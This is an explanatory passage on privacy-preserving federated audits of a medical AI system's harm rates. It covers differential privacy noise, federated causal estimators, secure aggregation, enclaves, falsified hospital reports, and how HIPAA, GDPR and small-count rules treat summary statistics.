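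Noise of that size can make the estimator's weights impossible to compute. If 2% of the target's 300 patients have implants, there is a 37% chance that the noisy share will be below zero, and no set of positive weights can make a source site's patients match a negative share. The hospitals could replace it with a small positive number, but the weights would then depend on a guess. Sending a few covariates that strongly affect the AI's errors would be better than sending 20 that are all obscured by noise.

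Larger weights let one record change an estimate more, so hiding that record takes more noise. In the earlier example, each of hospital A's checked older cases counts as 7 of 1,000 when A's records stand in for B's. One record could therefore change A's estimate by about 0.7 points, even if we treat the weights as fixed. Hiding that change with a privacy budget of 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1 point. If hospitals allowed weights of up to 100, the standard deviation would be about 14 points. Stewardson and colleagues prove a similar result for propensity scores. If outcomes lie between $-C$ and $C$ and every propensity score lies between $\omega$ and $1-\omega$, one record among $n$ can change a weighted treatment effect by up to $2C/(n\omega)$. Capping the weights more tightly reduces the noise needed but biases the estimate if the large weights were correct.

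Privacy noise obscures rare harm more than common errors. For a harm rate of 0.1% and 300 patients, sampling error is about 0.18 percentage points, but the noise needed for a privacy budget of 1 is still 0.47 points.

The same noise also increases the number of cases needed to certify a harm rate. Suppose the hospitals want to certify a rate below 1 in 1,000, release one noisy total with a privacy budget of 1, and split the certificate's 5% chance of error evenly between noise and sampling. If the noisy total is zero, the true count could still be as high as 2, so they need about 7,200 cases instead of the 3,000 they would need without noise. If each of ten hospitals adds its own noise before reporting, the true count could be as high as 8 when the noisy total is zero, and they need about 15,800 cases.

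That gap follows a general pattern. *Optimal Cox regression under federated differential privacy* (2025) finds that the error due to privacy is $\sqrt S$ times as large when each of $S$ equal sites must meet the privacy requirement separately as when noise is added once to the pooled data. For ten hospitals, the factor is about 3.2.

Privacy budgets add up over time and across hospitals. A hospital that releases an update every month with $\varepsilon=1$ has used a total of 12 by the end of the year, which leaves almost no formal protection. If two hospitals each release one such update, a patient with records at both has a combined budget of 2, and the attacker's confidence can rise from 50% to 88% instead of 73%. Koga and colleagues assume that nobody belongs to more than one site, but 35% of patients did in the Indiana network described earlier.

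### Private estimates from several hospitals

Of the published methods, the one Koga and colleagues presented at an IEEE conference in 2024 is the most similar to the estimators in the previous sections. Each site calculates a treatment effect and its variance and adds noise to both. A server that nobody has to trust then considers every possible group of sites and picks the group whose combined estimate appears to have the smallest variance.

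For a randomised trial, the site compares the treated and untreated averages. For other data, it matches each patient with someone who has exactly the same covariates but the opposite treatment. Matching is hard to keep private because one record can change the estimate enormously. Suppose 299 treated patients all had an injury and the only untreated patient did not. Every treated patient is then matched with that one person, and the estimated effect is as large as possible. If that person had been treated instead, there would be no matches and the estimate would be zero. Koga and colleagues therefore adjust the amount of noise to the data. They add much less when each kind of patient has similar numbers of treated and untreated people, which is safe as long as changing one record doesn't abruptly change the amount of noise.

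The method was tested on five datasets, including a stroke trial with about 19,000 patients. Choosing which sites to include usually did about as well as the better of two simple rules, using every site or using only the largest. Adding data sometimes made the result worse, because a large site with a strict privacy budget sent very noisy numbers. In the two smallest datasets, with 747 and 722 people, the first site had a privacy budget of 5, so accuracy there came with little formal privacy.

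This method doesn't solve the two-hospital problem because it assumes that all the sites' patients come from the same population. It therefore has no density-ratio weights and would average A's 3.2% and B's 6.2% as if they measured the same thing. For the real datasets, the tests measured how far the noise moved the estimate, but not the estimate's distance from the true value or how often an interval contained that value.

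Newer work is more flexible but mostly handles one dataset at a time. *Model Agnostic Differentially Private Causal Inference* (2025) lets analysts use any outcome or propensity model. It splits the data into parts, fits a model on each, and averages the models' predictions for patients they were not fitted to, which limits the influence of any single record. It then adds Gaussian noise. The method gives valid confidence intervals and can combine several private estimates. *PrivATE* (2025) builds private confidence intervals around a doubly robust estimator. Stewardson and colleagues group patients with similar propensity scores into blocks and add noise to each block's counts and totals. This often cuts the error by 75% or more compared with earlier private methods, but their estimator is not doubly robust. They describe the research on private treatment effects as "sparse as well as new".

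No published proof of differential privacy seems to cover a multiply robust federated estimator. The coordinator's weighting and combining would be easy to cover, because later calculations can't weaken the protection of numbers that are already differentially private. The hospitals would need to show only that each number in the protocol table has enough noise. That is simple for an average, but harder for regression coefficients and corrections, because changing one record can shift the fitted models and all the weights.

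The statistical half of the proof is the bigger gap. With a fixed privacy budget and a fixed list of numbers, the privacy noise shrinks like $1/n$ while sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the large-sample theory might well still hold. But at 300 patients the noise can be three times the sampling error, so the interval would have to allow for noise in the weights, in the target's estimate and in the comparison between sites. The experiments with Fed-SRC showed that a certificate that ignores privacy noise can fail almost every time.

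### Secure aggregation and enclaves

Hospitals can also use cryptography to hide their individual numbers. In secure aggregation, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its report and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C found 2, 0 and 1 injuries. A and B agree on 57, A and C on 210, and B and C on 84. A sends 2 + 57 + 210 = 269, B sends 0 − 57 + 84 = 27, and C sends 1 − 210 − 84 = −293. Each report looks random, but the total is 3. (Real systems use much larger numbers that wrap around, so that a report's size gives nothing away, and they have ways to cope when a hospital drops out.)

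The total is still exposed. If the coordinator learns the totals for this week and next, the subtraction attack still works. If hospitals A and B share their counts, they can subtract them from the total to learn C's. With only two hospitals, each always learns the other's count.

Secure aggregation therefore works best with differential privacy. Each of ten hospitals can add a small share of the noise, so the total contains only as much noise as one hospital would otherwise add. In the example above, that is the difference between 7,200 and 15,800 cases. The protection weakens if several hospitals reveal their shares of the noise to the coordinator.

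Adding up hidden counts is enough to calculate an average harm rate or the exact metrics of Stricker and colleagues. They warn that sending true and predicted labels reveals statistical information about a participant's data, and suggest combining quantities before sending them where the metric allows it. Adding up hidden counts is not enough for FACE or MR_L1, which compare each source's estimate with the target's, or for RIFL, which compares every pair of sites. Those methods need one of the other tools in Guo and colleagues' survey. Secure multi-party computation lets sites calculate more complicated results without showing each other the inputs, and homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. Both are slower than sending the numbers openly. The output can also reveal information, since a site weight of zero shows everyone that the hospital's figure disagreed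 with the target's.

An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Hospitals could check which program the enclave is running, send it encrypted data, and receive only the result. The enclave could run any estimator, including one that uses individual influence-function values. But the hospitals would have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by exploiting flaws in processors. If the hospitals sent whole records, the project would also no longer be federated.

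McWeeney's framework for joint training requires homomorphic encryption or differential privacy only when both the data and the model are high-risk. It classifies protected health information as high-risk but linear models as low-risk. An audit that used simple regressions for retrospective quality improvement could therefore be exempt, even though the subtraction attack works on any exact average.

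### When a hospital sends false numbers

Hospitals and vendors may have reasons to make an AI system look safe. A coordinator who sees each hospital's report can at least notice that one hospital found no injuries in 3,000 cases while similar hospitals found about five each. Secure aggregation removes that check because the coordinator sees only the total. If nine hospitals found 8 injuries between them, the tenth could enter −8 to bring the total to zero.

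A range proof can block this trick by showing that a hidden number lies between, say, 0 and 300 without revealing it. It can't detect a hospital that found 3 injuries and entered 0. To catch that, someone has to check the cases. For instance, the shared panel described earlier could re-read a random sample at each hospital.

Differential privacy also makes small false reports harder to detect. With a privacy budget of 1, the noise in a count is larger than 2 in about 14% of reports, so the coordinator can't easily tell a report that hides two injuries from an honest one that the noise has lowered.

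*Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (2026) studies privacy and corrupt data together and finds that their combined loss of accuracy can exceed the larger of the two separate losses. The sites that are most useful when privacy is the only concern may not be the most useful when some of the data are corrupt. In one of the paper's examples, the best achievable accuracy, apart from minor factors, comes from a group of sites that holds a vanishing share of the data.

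Screening out unusual sites offers only partial protection. The penalized regression keeps sources whose estimates are close to the target's, so a dishonest source that knew the target's estimate could report a slightly lower one and keep most of its weight. Hospitals could prevent this by committing to their numbers before anyone sees the target's estimate. McWeeney thinks a malicious individual inside a medical centre is unlikely and worries more about federations with outside partners. In an audit, the obvious outside partner is the vendor, so it should probably not run the coordinator.

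### How the law treats summaries

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects health information that could identify a person, so it doesn't cover a summary that can't identify anyone. A hospital can meet the rule's standard for de-identified data by removing 18 kinds of identifier, as long as it doesn't know that what remains could identify someone. Alternatively, it can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The rule doesn't exempt data just because it is a summary, and it sets no privacy budget.

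The list of identifiers is a poor guide to privacy when counts are small. It allows a category for everyone aged 90 or over, so "one injury among patients aged 90 or over" contains no listed identifier, yet local people might easily know who the patient was. Expert determination suits a federated audit better because the expert can consider all the numbers the hospital plans to release and how often it will update them.

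A separate US rule, in force since 2025, restricts transfers of bulk sensitive personal data, including de-identified health and genomic data, to people and organisations linked to certain countries, such as China and Russia. It is less clear how the rule would apply to averages alone, but a network with foreign partners would need legal advice before sending anything more detailed.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, doesn't apply to anonymous information. Information is anonymous if nobody could use it to identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use, including combining it with other data. The regulation's preamble says that statistical results should be aggregate data, not personal data, and that nobody should use them to make decisions about a particular person. A rate based on thousands of patients would normally count as anonymous,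 but two exact averages for groups that differ by one patient might not, because someone could use them to work out that patient's data.

Fitted models are less clearly anonymous. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that an AI model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. The same reasoning could apply to a regression with 20 coefficients, although it is much less likely than a large neural network to contain a patient's details. The hospital also needs a legal basis for analyzing its own records, even if everything it sends out is anonymous.

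Hospitals often follow simpler rules about small numbers. Researchers who use US Medicare data, for example, may not publish counts from 1 to 10. If that rule applied to each hospital's report, it would hide nearly every count an audit of rare harm needs. If ten hospitals each found two injuries, all ten would have to withhold their figures, and nobody could calculate the total of 20. Secure aggregation would let the coordinator see that total without seeing any single hospital's count.
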